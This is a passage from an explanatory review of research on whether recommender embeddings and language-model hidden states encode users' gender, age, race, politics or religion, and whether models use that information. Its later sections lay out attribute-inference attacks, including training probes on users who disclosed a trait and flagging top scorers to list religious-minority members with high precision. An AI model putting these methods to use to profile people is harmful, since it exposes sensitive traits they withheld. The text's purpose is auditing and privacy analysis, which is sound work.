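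Control tasks are less useful when each user has only one embedding. A probe cannot predict random labels for users it has not seen, so every probe will score about 50 per cent. They are more useful when the same people appear in both training and testing. Giving each person one random label for all their embeddings would then show how much of a probe's success could come from recognising individuals.

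*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to using control tasks. It argues that the best model for a control task only memorises, so the task may be trivial and very different from the real one.

Shuffling can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes a language model's internal states at successive points in its reasoning. A state's position alone gives some information about the outcome the probe predicts, so one control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only from position. Probes trained on the real labels had an average AUC 0.28 higher than these controls for one model and 0.26 higher for another.

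The same method can separate taste from activity. In the data that Ganhör and colleagues used, men had rated an average of 174 films and women 144. For music, the averages were 153 tracks and 101. An embedding that recorded only how active people were would therefore reveal something about gender. To allow for this, a researcher could group users by activity level and shuffle the gender labels within each group. If the real probe had an AUC of 0.70 and probes trained on the shuffled labels averaged 0.58, activity would explain less than half of the real probe's advantage over guessing.

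Kozaczuk and colleagues used a similar control when they looked for patterns of taste in film viewers' embeddings. They compared viewers who scored highly on a pattern with others who had watched about as many films. If the two groups watched the same kinds of film, they relabelled the pattern as a measure of heavy viewing.

A probe can also succeed by detecting purchases of one type of item. H&M's Divided line includes cheap dresses aimed at young people, so a probe for age might mainly detect who buys from that line. Rebuilding the embeddings without it would show whether age can also be predicted from customers' other purchases.

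A company that wants to know whether its embeddings reveal gender should not control for activity or item type, because anyone trying to predict gender could use both. Controls are appropriate for testing whether women and men with similar levels of activity have different tastes.

### POLAR, a test for single users

Bento, Buzelin and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, developed a test that gives each user a separate result. It adds an invented word for each author to BERT, a language model, and places that word at the start of all the author's posts. Further training turns the invented word's embedding into a summary of how the author writes. Because it lies in the same space as the embeddings of ordinary words, the test can compare it with two lists of words, A and B:

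*s* = (average similarity to A − average similarity to B) / standard deviation of all the similarities

Suppose a user's embedding has similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 to the two words in list A, and 0.1 and 0 to the two in list B. The averages differ by 0.2, and the standard deviation of all four similarities is 0.11. Dividing the first by the second gives an *s* of about 1.8. To test whether this could be chance, POLAR shuffles the words between the lists. Four words allow only six arrangements, and two are at least as extreme as the original, so the *p*-value is one in three. Longer lists can give much stronger evidence. POLAR uses 2,000 random shuffles and corrects for testing many users at once.

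Bento and colleagues first tried this on 1,140 Twitter bots and 1,140 human accounts. Scores comparing words about scams and finance with words about daily life separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.96. Combining all four pairs of word lists did no better.

They then applied it to 2,082 users of Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. For racial slurs compared with neutral words, the average score was 1.33, and every user's score was statistically significant. Every user's score was also significant for three other lists of slurs and jargon, and for a comparison of negative and positive words. No user's score was significant for violence or general toxicity.

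Such all-or-nothing results are surprising for a method designed to reveal differences between users, especially with only about five sentences per user. They may be because all the invented words share some feature that brings them closer to one list. Shuffling the words would not detect this, because it tests for differences between the two lists, not between users. Comparing each score with the forum's average, or with scores for people on an ordinary forum, would reveal more about individuals.

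POLAR also measures closeness to words, not demographic attributes. If a researcher scores users against lists of words associated with women and men, a man who often writes about his wife and daughters might appear close to the women's list. The researcher would still need users whose gender is known to test whether the scores predict gender.

A test that scores named individuals without training labels could be used to monitor them. Bento and colleagues say that their code "explicitly forbids surveillance/profiling uses" and that they release no link between tokens and accounts. But they suggest that rising scores could give early warning of radicalisation, which would require tracking individuals. Their evidence for rising scores comes from users they selected for having the fastest increases, so it doesn't show that such increases are common.

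### Sparse autoencoders and mixtures of behaviour

Clustering usually puts each user in one group, but a person may be both a keen gardener and a new parent. Kozaczuk and colleagues, a team at Amazon, allow for this with their model of users as mixtures of behaviours, which the first section described. To find the behaviours, they train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding *u* as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list:

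*ŵ* = ReLU(*Wu* + *b*) and *û* = *Dŵ*

The columns of *D* are the directions, and *ŵ* gives the user's weight on each one. ReLU turns negative weights into zeros. Training minimises

‖*u* − *û*‖² + λ Σⱼ *ŵ*ⱼ

The first term keeps the reconstruction *û* close to the original, and the second pushes most of the weights to zero. For MovieLens embeddings of 256 numbers, the list had 1,024 directions, and the average user had weights above zero on about 80 of them. A language model then named each direction by comparing the histories of ten users with high weights on it and ten users with zero weight on it.

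To check whether the method finds real behaviours, the team created 100,000 artificial shoppers from known mixtures of 75 behaviours, such as "dog lover" and "new parent". They trained a recommender on the shoppers' purchases and applied several methods to its embeddings. The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 behaviours, while a version of K-means that allows several weights per user recovered about half. The artificial data followed the team's own theory of how behaviour works, so this was a favourable test.

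With real data, an analyst can search for a type of person in plain language. A language model chooses the directions whose names fit the description, and the system ranks users by their weights on those directions. One test used Amazon purchase histories to search for people who had become parents or moved house in 2021, and checked the results against a survey. Averaged over the two searches, the top-ranked users were 5.3 times as likely as the whole sample to have reported the event, compared with 4.3 times for K-means. On MovieLens, the two methods ranked users about equally well.

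Demographic searches were much less successful. For 14 labels covering the age, gender and occupation of MovieLens users, the AUC was 0.58 for one recommender's embeddings and 0.60 for another's. The method relied on a language model's predictions of which tastes go with, say, being a woman or a student, and was never trained on demographic labels. A probe trained on the labels might do considerably better, so these figures are not an upper limit on what the embeddings encode.

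The named directions are useful for a demographic check mainly because they can suggest which behaviours carry the demographic information. A researcher could compare women's and men's average weights on each direction. With 1,024 directions and a 5 per cent significance threshold, about 51 would show a significant difference by chance even if women and men did not differ on any of them, so the comparison also needs a correction for multiple tests.

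Kozaczuk and colleagues acknowledge that plain-language search creates a privacy risk by making sensitive traits, such as recent life events, easier to infer. Anyone who has the embeddings and the histories of the example users needed to name the directions could make these inferences. But naming the directions can also help a company find the sensitive ones and restrict their use.

### A protocol for reporting a demographic check

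1. State the question, the source of the labels, the number of users in each group and the number left out.
2. Set aside test users before training any probe, and keep all of a person's embeddings on the same side of the split.
3. Use a map only as a first look. Beattie and colleagues give the same advice, and prefer PCA to t-SNE.
4. Report a linear and a non-linear probe, with balanced accuracy or AUC, the chance level, a margin of error and the accuracy for each group.
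5. Run a permutation test. If the question is about taste, shuffle labels within bands of activity as well.
6. If the question is about clusters, report the adjusted Rand index or the share of neighbours from the same group, with its chance level and its highest possible value.
7. List every attribute, method and setting tried, including those that found nothing. For a negative result, give the smallest difference that the test could reliably have detected.

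## Whether a model uses the demographic information it encodes

A probe that predicts gender from user embeddings shows that the embeddings contain the information, but not that the information affects what the model recommends. To test for an effect, researchers have to change or remove the information and see whether the outputs change. Such experiments have found models that encode information they don't use. Other studies have found small differences in how models treat groups that the models can barely tell apart.

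### What removing a direction can show

For the six film fans in the first section, a probe could predict gender perfectly from the first number in each embedding. Setting that number to zero would lower Ana's predicted rating for the old romance from 5 to 3.5, and the recommender would no longer explain 70 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Removing the hypothetical third number from that section, which also recorded gender, would not change any predicted ratings.

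In a real embedding, the information is rarely in a single column. Researchers therefore look for a direction *w*, a list of weights scaled to length 1, along which women and men differ. They then subtract the part of each user's embedding *u* that lies along it:

*u*′ = *u* − (*u* · *w*)*w*

The model computes its outputs again from *u*′, with everything else unchanged. If they differ, the model was using something along that direction.

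The predictions may depend on something other than gender. The first number in the example measures taste, so removing it shows only that the predictions depend on a taste that differs between women and men. It doesn't show that a woman and a man with the same tastes would get different predictions, and in this recommender they would get the same ones.

### Where the distinction comes from

Two 2020 studies showed that language models can encode information they do not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still distinguish past from present tense in the networks' sentence representations with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, about the same as for networks trained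 on mixed tenses.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the networks started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to between 61 and 64 per cent, still above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Similarly, if a company feeds user embeddings from one model into another, a probe of the second model might find gender only because the first model had encoded it.

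Networks can also encode pure noise. In another test, the task was to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings. A probe detected the *c* well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. They conclude that a negative probe result can be more informative than a positive one, since a model can't use information its representation doesn't contain.

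In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned removing information into a general test of whether a model uses it. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for some property, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT predicted words without that information.

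Removing anything from a representation may damage it, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
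| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe easily detected the starts of phrases, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT was using that information. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage.

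A second check was to give the removed property back as an explicit label and retrain the last step of the model. This fully restored BERT's accuracy for parts of speech, but accuracy for grammatical relations reached only 74 per cent, so the removal had taken other information too. In the film example, giving the recommender everyone's gender would restore six sevenths of what it lost when the first number was removed. That still wouldn't show that it had been using gender, because the label would only be a proxy for taste.

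A finding that a model does not use a property applies only to the task tested. When BERT had to guess hidden words instead of words it could see, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from an early layer of BERT, later layers recovered most of the information.

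The result also depends on the removal method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the test for three properties. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property itself for two of the three. This did not happen with mean projection or LEACE, which erase the property more precisely.

Research on how models work internally now routinely distinguishes the information a model encodes from the information it uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, doesn't count probing alone as an explanation of a model's mechanism. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a language model's internal states into features, then ranked the features by their weight in a probe and by how strongly they affected the output. Many features with a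 large weight in the probe had little effect on the output, though some ranked high on both measures.

### Political positions in X's recommender

The most detailed test on a real platform was done on X, formerly Twitter. In *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) used a browser plug-in to collect more than 2.5 million "Who to follow" recommendations that X showed to 682 volunteers in France between January 2023 and May 2024.

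X does not publish its users' embeddings, so the researchers reconstructed them for 26,509 accounts. X's engineers had described the system's design in papers: each account has a vector of 256 numbers, and the score for recommending account *t* to user *s* is

(φₛ + φᵣ) · φₜ

where φₛ and φₜ are the two accounts' vectors and φᵣ is a vector for the type of link, such as "follow". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained vectors that gave high scores to the recommendations and follows they had observed, and low scores to other pairs. On recommendations left out of training, the reconstruction had an AUC of 0.70, so it is a useful approximation of X's system, but far from a copy.

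They then used canonical correlation analysis to look for political and demographic information. In general, this method takes two sets of measurements and finds the weighted sum of each that makes the two sums correlate most strongly. Here one set is a single attribute *a*, such as age, so the method only has to find the direction *w* that maximises

correlation between *u*ᵢ · *w* and *a*ᵢ, over all users *i*

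This gives the same direction as an ordinary linear regression of the attribute on the 256 numbers. For the six film fans, with women coded as 1 and men as −1, the direction would use only the first number. The correlation would be 0.93 rather than 1 because people of the same gender differ in how strongly they prefer one kind of film.

For the X accounts, the correlation was 0.887 for left-right position, 0.562 for age and 0.384 for gender. Squaring these figures shows that the best direction for each attribute accounts for 79, 32 and 15 per cent of its variation, respectively. Because the method chooses 256 weights, it will find some correlation even in shuffled data, but for left-right position only 1 per cent of shuffles gave a correlation above 0.194.

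The political direction was also largely separate from the age and gender directions. Accounts' positions along it had rank correlations of 0.172 and −0.275, respectively, with their positions along those two. The system's sorting of people by politics was therefore not just a by-product of sorting them by age and gender.

The gap between 0.887 for politics and 0.384 for gender may be exaggerated, because the labels differ in quality. A program guessed age and gender from profile pictures, names and biographies. Its F1 scores were 0.82 for age and 0.84 for gender among volunteers who had stated these attributes, and random errors in such labels lower a correlation. The left-right positions, available for 8,249 accounts, were based on which members of parliament each account followed. The reconstruction also learned partly from who follows whom, which may explain some of the agreement on politics.

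To test whether the political information affected the recommendations, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti removed the left-right direction, looked for the next best one, and repeated this until the remaining correlation was no longer significant. They generated 50 recommendations for each user before and after the removal. The accounts recommended afterwards were more politically diverse, measured by the standard deviation of their left-right positions. The effect size was 0.477. If diversity follows a bell curve, the average user's recommendations were then more diverse than those of about 68 per cent of users had been before.

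Removing political information from the embeddings hardly changed the topics that the recommended accounts posted about. The average similarity was 0.948, where 1 means identical. But the new embeddings were 20.6 per cent less informative about which recommendations X had actually shown, a loss of accuracy that comparing topics doesn't measure.

This is good evidence that the reconstruction uses political information, but weaker evidence that X does, because nobody changed the embeddings on the platform. The main article doesn't compare the effect with removing the same number of random directions. Removing left-right information did change the recommendations more than removing any other attribute the researchers tried, but a strongly encoded attribute may also take more rounds to remove.

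The volunteers were mostly left-leaning men over 35 who used X in a browser, and the reconstruction depends somewhat on who they were. When the researchers trained it only on recommendations shown to volunteers over 35, the resulting embeddings matched the originals with an *R*² of 0.55, compared with 0.85 when they repeated the training on the same data.

The researchers call the profiling inadvertent because nothing in X's published design calls for political opinions, and they argue that it creates a problem under European data-protection law. In a partly simulated experiment, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (*How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, 2026) found that recommenders can form such representations from minimal data of a kind most platforms have. Removing these representations may not always increase diversity. In slides on a recommender of media outlets, Faverjon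 reports that reducing political information lowered both political bias and diversity.

### Prompts that differ only in a stated identity

Language models allow a more direct test, because a researcher can change a person's stated gender and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fair on the Surface?*, using a benchmark called FairGap. They gave six open-weight models a list of films, books or games that a user had liked and asked for ten recommendations. The prompts came in pairs, with one including the sentence "The user is a woman" and the other "The user is a man". Other pairs varied the user's age (20s or 50s) or race (Black or white).

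For each pair, they measured an output shift and a hidden shift. The output shift is how much the two lists of recommendations differ, with more weight on the top places. It runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. The hidden shift is how much the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing the prompt, differ. It is 1 minus their cosine similarity at the end of the prompt, averaged over four layers, with more weight on layers where a probe predicts the attribute well.

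The output shifts were often large, mostly between 0.4 and 0.98. The user's history was the same in both prompts, so the difference must come from the statement of identity, but some of it may reflect the models' general sensitivity to wording. For one model, the output shift for age was 0.62 with "in their 20s" and "in their 50s", but 0.47 with "a 25-year-old" and "a 55-year-old". A pair of sentences about something irrelevant, such as being left-handed or right-handed, would show how much the lists change in response to details that shouldn't matter.

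The two shifts were only weakly related across users. Their rank correlation exceeded 0.22 in only 10 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and attribute, and the highest was 0.379. Lu and colleagues draw attention to users whose hidden states moved a lot while their recommendations stayed similar, because a test of outputs alone would miss the change in hidden states. When they split the users of one model at the median of each shift, 23 per cent fell into this group. But 25 per cent would be expected to if the two shifts were unrelated, so the group's size provides little evidence beyond the weak correlation.

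The model computes its recommendations from the hidden states, so a weak correlation doesn't make them irrelevant. The correlation may be weak because the hidden shift counts movement in every direction equally, while the recommendations may depend on only a few directions. It also varies with where researchers read the hidden states. For one model's film recommendations, Lu and colleagues found a correlation for gender of −0.244 at the words stating the gender, 0.064 at the end of the prompt and 0.181 when they averaged over the whole prompt.

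They then tried to remove gender from the hidden states. At the five layers where the average states for "woman" and "man" differed most, they subtracted the direction between those averages. The shift in the hidden states fell each time, but the shift in the output rose.

| Model and domain | Hidden shift before | Hidden shift after | Output shift before | Output shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
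| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.0068 | 0.0009 | 0.400 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0.381 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.359 | 0.764 |

For Qwen3-32B, the hidden shift fell almost eightfold while the output shift more than doubled. Anyone who checked only the hidden states would have concluded that the model had become fairer.

The reason for this is less clear. The models may have used gender information that lay outside the removed direction, or the intervention may have disrupted them so that small differences between prompts had larger effects. Lu and colleagues don't report the effect of removing random directions, which would help distinguish these explanations. They measured the effect only for gender, in these three cases, and their figures for steering on race and age are estimates.

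### Cues that users never state as an identity

People often reveal things about themselves indirectly, for instance by mentioning Kwanzaa or using teenage slang. When a language model adapts its answers to such cues, researchers call it implicit personalisation. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied this with pairs of artificial conversations on the same topics, one with cues and one without. Both conversations ended with a request for five films. The researchers tested nine kinds of cue on five models, with 50 pairs for each.

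Cues associated with Black people and with children changed the recommendations of all five models. Cues associated with white people changed none of them significantly, perhaps because the models' default recommendations already resembled those for white users.

In this study, the hidden states predicted the output much better. The size of the difference in hidden states between two paired conversations correlated with the change in recommendations at up to 0.87, although the correlation was far weaker for many cues. One likely reason for the contrast with FairGap is that Yan and colleagues first used an intervention to find the layers that carried the cue's effect, then measured the difference only in those layers.

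They also tried to suppress the effect. For each kind of cue, they averaged the differences in hidden states to get a direction *v*, and changed each hidden state *h* to

*h*′ = *h* − α(*h* · *v*)*v*

Setting α = 1 removes the direction. In conversations that also had age cues, this lowered the share of recommended films associated with the cued race by 13 percentage points in one model, Qwen3-8B, or about 0.6 of a film in each list of five. Removing a random direction instead had almost no effect, so the result was specific to the original direction.

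However, this result used α = 5, which reverses the direction and makes it four times as strong rather than just removing it. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can change the recommendations, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

The intervention also often failed to isolate one attribute. When conversations contained two kinds of cue, the targeted content fell significantly in 7 of 18 tests, and content linked to the other attribute stayed the same in only 3 of those 7. In Mistral-7B, removing the gender direction reduced gender-associated films by 17 percentage points and barely affected race-associated ones. In Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction also reduced age-associated films.

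Even a clean result would not show what the direction represents. A model that recommends films about Black history after a mention of Kwanzaa may have inferred the user's race, or it may just be continuing the subject. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations. The same problem arises with the film fans, where gender and a taste for romances lie along the same direction.

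### When the topic stands in for the group

Real conversations suggest that the topic often affects a model's answers more than the user's demographics do. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used about 34,500 conversations between language models and people who had reported attributes such as age, gender and ethnicity. They added a question about salary, benefits, medicine, law or politics to the end of each conversation and compared the answers of three models.

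The models treated groups slightly differently. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between any two groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

The models' hidden states also contained little linear information about users' demographics. Even when a probe had to choose between only two equally common groups, its F1 was at most about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A stronger model, Kimi K2.6, guessed seven attributes from each conversation, but it did better than always choosing the most common answer for only two of them, gender and English proficiency.

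The topic of the conversation was generally the best predictor of the answer. Talking about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, while talking about budgets or job searches led to lower ones. Younger people talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower recommendations. So a model can treat age groups differently without estimating anyone's age.

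In one comparison, Gemma's salary recommendations varied more with the topic people discussed than with their demographic group. When two people discussed the same topic, their recommended salaries differed by an average of 1,494 dollars if they belonged to the same group and 1,508 if they didn't. When they discussed different topics, the figures were 1,678 and 1,681. A different topic therefore added more than 170 dollars to the average difference, while a different group added at most 14.

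However, topics explain only part of the small group differences. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical models, the influence of the demographic attributes fell by about 14 per cent. Other aspects of how people write, or topics more specific than the categories in the data, may explain some of the rest.

Most of this evidence is correlational, but some of it comes close to an experiment. In one of the two datasets, many participants received a prepared opening question at random. Their personal characteristics could not have determined the topic of those conversations, so differences between topics in them probably reflect the effect of the topic.

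### Which claims a cluster map can support

A map of user embeddings describes the model's representations, but the model doesn't use the map in its calculations. A cluster can suggest what to test, such as whether recommendations depend on the direction that separates its members from everyone else. Any such test requires changing the full embeddings or the inputs.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
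|---|---|
| Users of the same gender tend to have similar embeddings | A map as a first look, then a count of neighbours in the full embedding |
| The embedding encodes gender | A probe that works on new users |
| Recommendations depend on something that predicts gender | Removing it changes them more than removing random directions does |
| Gender itself affects recommendations for people with the same history | Changing only the gender that the model receives as an input or reads in a prompt |
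| Recommendations don't depend on gender information in the embedding | They stay the same after removal, and neither linear nor non-linear probes can still find gender |

Many recommenders never receive gender as an input, so nobody can change it directly. The closest substitute is to compare women and men with nearly identical histories. A model whose only input is the history must give the same recommendations to users with identical histories. Any difference between its recommendations to women and men therefore comes from differences in their behaviour or in how the platform recorded it.

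Models that share the same embeddings may differ in whether they use the demographic information in them. If a company finds that its film recommender ignores a direction that predicts gender, another team's model may still learn to use that direction to choose advertisements or assess risk. The company would have to test each model separately. A probe of the shared embeddings is still useful because it shows what information all of these models could use.

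## What others can infer from an embedding, and how data-protection law treats it

Anyone who obtains user embeddings can train a probe on users whose gender, age or ethnicity they know, then use it to guess that attribute for the other users. This is called attribute inference, and it works even if the original model never used the attribute. European data-protection law covers such a guess once someone has made it, but it is less clear whether the embedding counts as sensitive data before then.

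### Who could make the inference

The people best placed to do this already work with the embeddings. Others could receive them from the company or steal them.

| Who holds the embeddings | What else they may have | Where they could get labelled users |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst at the company | Account details and histories | Users who filled in their profiles |
| A team building another product | That product's records, such as insurance applications | Customers whose age or sex the product records |
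| A partner company | Its own customer list | Customers the two companies share |
| A thief | Perhaps only the stolen file | Another leak with the same user IDs |

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data-protection regulators. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, includes intelligence agencies, investigative journalists, and people's friends and relatives among the possible attackers. It also warns companies against assuming that nobody will want to identify their users, because motives change and identification can happen by accident.

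The labelled users must have embeddings from the same trained model. Two runs of matrix factorisation on the same ratings can produce embeddings that differ by a rotation, and a probe trained on one run would then fail on the other. If the model has an encoder, anyone who can run it can compute embeddings from the histories of people whose gender they know, even if none of those people use the platform, and train a probe on those embeddings.

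A few labels may be enough to train a probe that infers gender from embeddings. In the 64-number example from the section on measurement, a simple probe trained on 50 women and 50 men came within about six percentage points of the best possible accuracy.

Users can't prevent others from inferring their religion by withholding it, because a probe can be trained on users who disclose theirs. Suppose 5 per cent of a million users state their religion. A probe trained on the embeddings of those 50,000 people produces a guess for each of the other 950,000, including those who deliberately left the field blank. The guesses may be less accurate than a test on the 50,000 suggests, since people who state their religion may behave differently from people who don't.

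### What the embedding adds to what someone already knew

The privacy risk depends on how much the embedding improves a guess. Bayes' rule gives the improvement for any attribute:

odds after = odds before × (share of the group that the probe flags / share of other users that it flags)

If the probe flags 84 per cent of women and 16 per cent of men, it flags women 5.25 times as often as men. When half of the users are women and the attacker knows nothing else, a flagged user's chance of being a woman rises from 50 to 84 per cent. If the attacker also has a first name that belongs to women 95 per cent of the time, the chance rises only from 95 to 99 per cent, assuming that names and embeddings are unrelated within each gender. The embedding therefore adds more risk of revealing gender to a file without names.

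For rare attributes, even a good probe is wrong about most of the people it flags. If 2 per cent of users belong to a religious minority and the probe is as accurate as before, a flagged user has only about a 10 per cent chance of belonging to it.

An attacker can make more reliable guesses by flagging only the users with the highest scores. Suppose the two groups' scores follow bell curves two standard deviations apart, as in the 64-number example, and the attacker sets the threshold to flag only one in a thousand users outside the minority. That threshold still catches 14 per cent of the minority. On a platform with a million users, the attacker's list would contain about 2,760 members of the minority and 980 other people, so 74 per cent of the names would be right. Average accuracy doesn't reveal that such a list is possible.

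In its draft, the EDPB similarly treats an attack as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset, provided the attacker can tell which guess to trust. For example, an attack fails if the attacker infers one employee's salary correctly but can't tell whose salary it is.

A map without clusters does not rule out any of this, because the attacker trains a probe on the full embeddings. The probe can detect attributes that don't show up on the map, as one did for ethnicity in Kim and colleagues' study of faces.

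### Voices, eye movements, typing and walking

Some security systems recognise people by how they speak, type, walk or move their eyes. They turn each recording into an embedding and compare it with the person's earlier ones. In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that produce such embeddings on nine datasets. They trained four kinds of probe to predict gender from each model's embeddings and reported the best result, which ranged from 50.2 to 94.8 per cent.

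They compared every result with 50 per cent, although most of the datasets have unequal numbers of women and men. The last column below gives a fairer baseline, based on the numbers of women and men in each full dataset.

| Signal | Dataset and model | Accuracy for gender | Always guessing the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | VoxCeleb1, WavLM | 94.8% | 55.2% |
| Eye movements | GazeBase, EKYT | 77.8% | 53.1% |
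| Walking | OU-ISIR, FG-FCN | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| Typing | KeyRecs, BehaveFormer | 69.1% | 60.6% |
| Walking | NUS-IGD, whuGAIT | 50.2% | 56.6% |

The evidence is very strong for voices but much weaker for typing. The KeyRecs accuracies are all multiples of 1/42, which suggests a test set of only 42 samples. On a set that small, an accuracy of 69.1 per cent would be only three or four more correct guesses than the baseline, which could easily be chance. In four of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the probe did no better than always guessing the larger group. Khan and colleagues' conclusion that every model reveals gender therefore goes beyond their data.

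How well probes do seems to depend on how a model learns as well as on what it measures. Probes did better on EKYT than on DeepEyedentification on all three eye-movement datasets. On GazeBase, they scored 77.8 per cent on EKYT and 57.6 per cent on DeepEyedentification. EKYT learns to place recordings of the same person close together, while DeepEyedentification learns to pick the right person from a fixed list. The two models also differ in design, so the training method may not be the only reason for the gap.

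Khan and colleagues then tried four ways of suppressing gender in the finished embeddings. To see how this affected accuracy, they measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the system rejects genuine users as often as it accepts impostors.

| Embeddings | Method | Gender accuracy before and after | Equal error rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, ECAPA-TDNN | Adversarial encoder-decoder | 86.1% → 52.1% | 0.9% → 1.0% |
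| Voice, WavLM | Adversarial encoder-decoder | 94.8% → 57.0% | 4.6% → 4.8% |
| Typing, touch only | Adversarial encoder-decoder | 62.0% → 50.0% | 15.4% → 16.2% |
| Typing, touch and motion | Incremental variable elimination | 63.5% → 55.4% | 12.2% → 44.7% |

An adversarial encoder-decoder is trained to rebuild each embedding while making gender harder for a classifier to detect. On voice embeddings, it removed most of the gender information that the probes could detect and barely affected recognition. Incremental variable elimination deletes the parts of the embedding most useful for predicting gender. It raised the equal error rate of one of the typing systems close to 50 per cent, which is no better than chance.

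Khan and colleagues conclude from such results that gender is easy to remove from voice embeddings because it occupies a separate part of them, and hard to remove from typing embeddings because it is entangled with identity. That would explain the pattern, but they infer this arrangement from how well suppression worked rather than measuring it independently. The third row of the table is also an exception, because there the encoder-decoder reduced gender prediction to chance with little loss of performance.

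PASS, a method for suppressing gender information, instead raised a probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 56.9 to 79.2 per cent on eye-movement data from 96 people. Applying a fixed rule to an embedding can't add information about gender that wasn't there. Either the first probe missed information already in the embedding, or the result is noise, or the method had learned from the test users' labels. If the first explanation is right, the probe's original near-chance result wrongly suggested that the embedding revealed little about gender.

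Suppression also protects people only from someone who receives the altered embeddings. The attacker Khan and colleagues describe has access to the authentication model itself, and could use its original output if that were still available.

### Brain scans

Hospitals may want to share embeddings of brain scans instead of the scans. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI* (2026), Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues tested whether this protects patients. They assumed an attacker has the embeddings, the public encoder that produced them and some other scans. They used five encoders and two datasets, OASIS-2 with 150 people and MIRIAD with 69.

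One attack used the closest embedding to look for another scan of the same person. The other used a probe trained to predict the patient's recorded sex. Each person's scans were all in either the training set or the test set, so the probe's accuracy couldn't come from matching test scans to people in the training set.

| Encoder | Same person found, OASIS-2 | Same person found, MIRIAD | Sex, OASIS-2 | Sex, MIRIAD |
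|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 92.1% | 99.4% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| DINO-ViT | 82.4% | 97.5% | 78.9% | 87.2% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 66.5% | 97.1% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 57.6% | 97.3% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SAM-Med3D | 13.9% | 77.5% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| Guessing | 0.7% | 1.4% | 50% | 50% |

The figures for sex are balanced accuracies. Matching people was easiest with AnatCL, which was also the encoder that gave the least accurate predictions of sex. Matching was hardest with SAM-Med3D, but it allowed sex to be predicted more accurately than three of the other four encoders did. A hospital that tested encoders only for re-identification would have picked SAM-Med3D and still exposed patients' sex.

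The difference may come partly from how each system prepares the scans. AnatCL's preparation warps every brain to fit a common template, which removes much of the variation in size, while SAM-Med3D's has no such step. Men's brains are larger on average, so size could help a probe predict sex. Bajar and colleagues didn't test this, and the encoders differ in many other ways.

Real attackers would probably match fewer people, because they would often have no other scan of the same person. In the experiment, every scan had at least one. Predicting sex doesn't require a match, only labelled scans from other people, so it would also work on patients the attacker has never come across.

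None of the encoders was trained to recognise patients, and DINO-ViT was trained only on ordinary photographs. General-purpose user embeddings may also reveal who people are, although brain anatomy is much more stable than taste in films.

### Chat logs with the personal details removed

An attacker who has users' text may not need any labelled users, because a language model has already learned associations between topics and groups. Zaman and Garimella (*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, 2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their own age, gender, religion or similar details, then used Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, to guess each person's age bracket, gender and country from the rest.

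| Attribute | Language model | Conventional classifier | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

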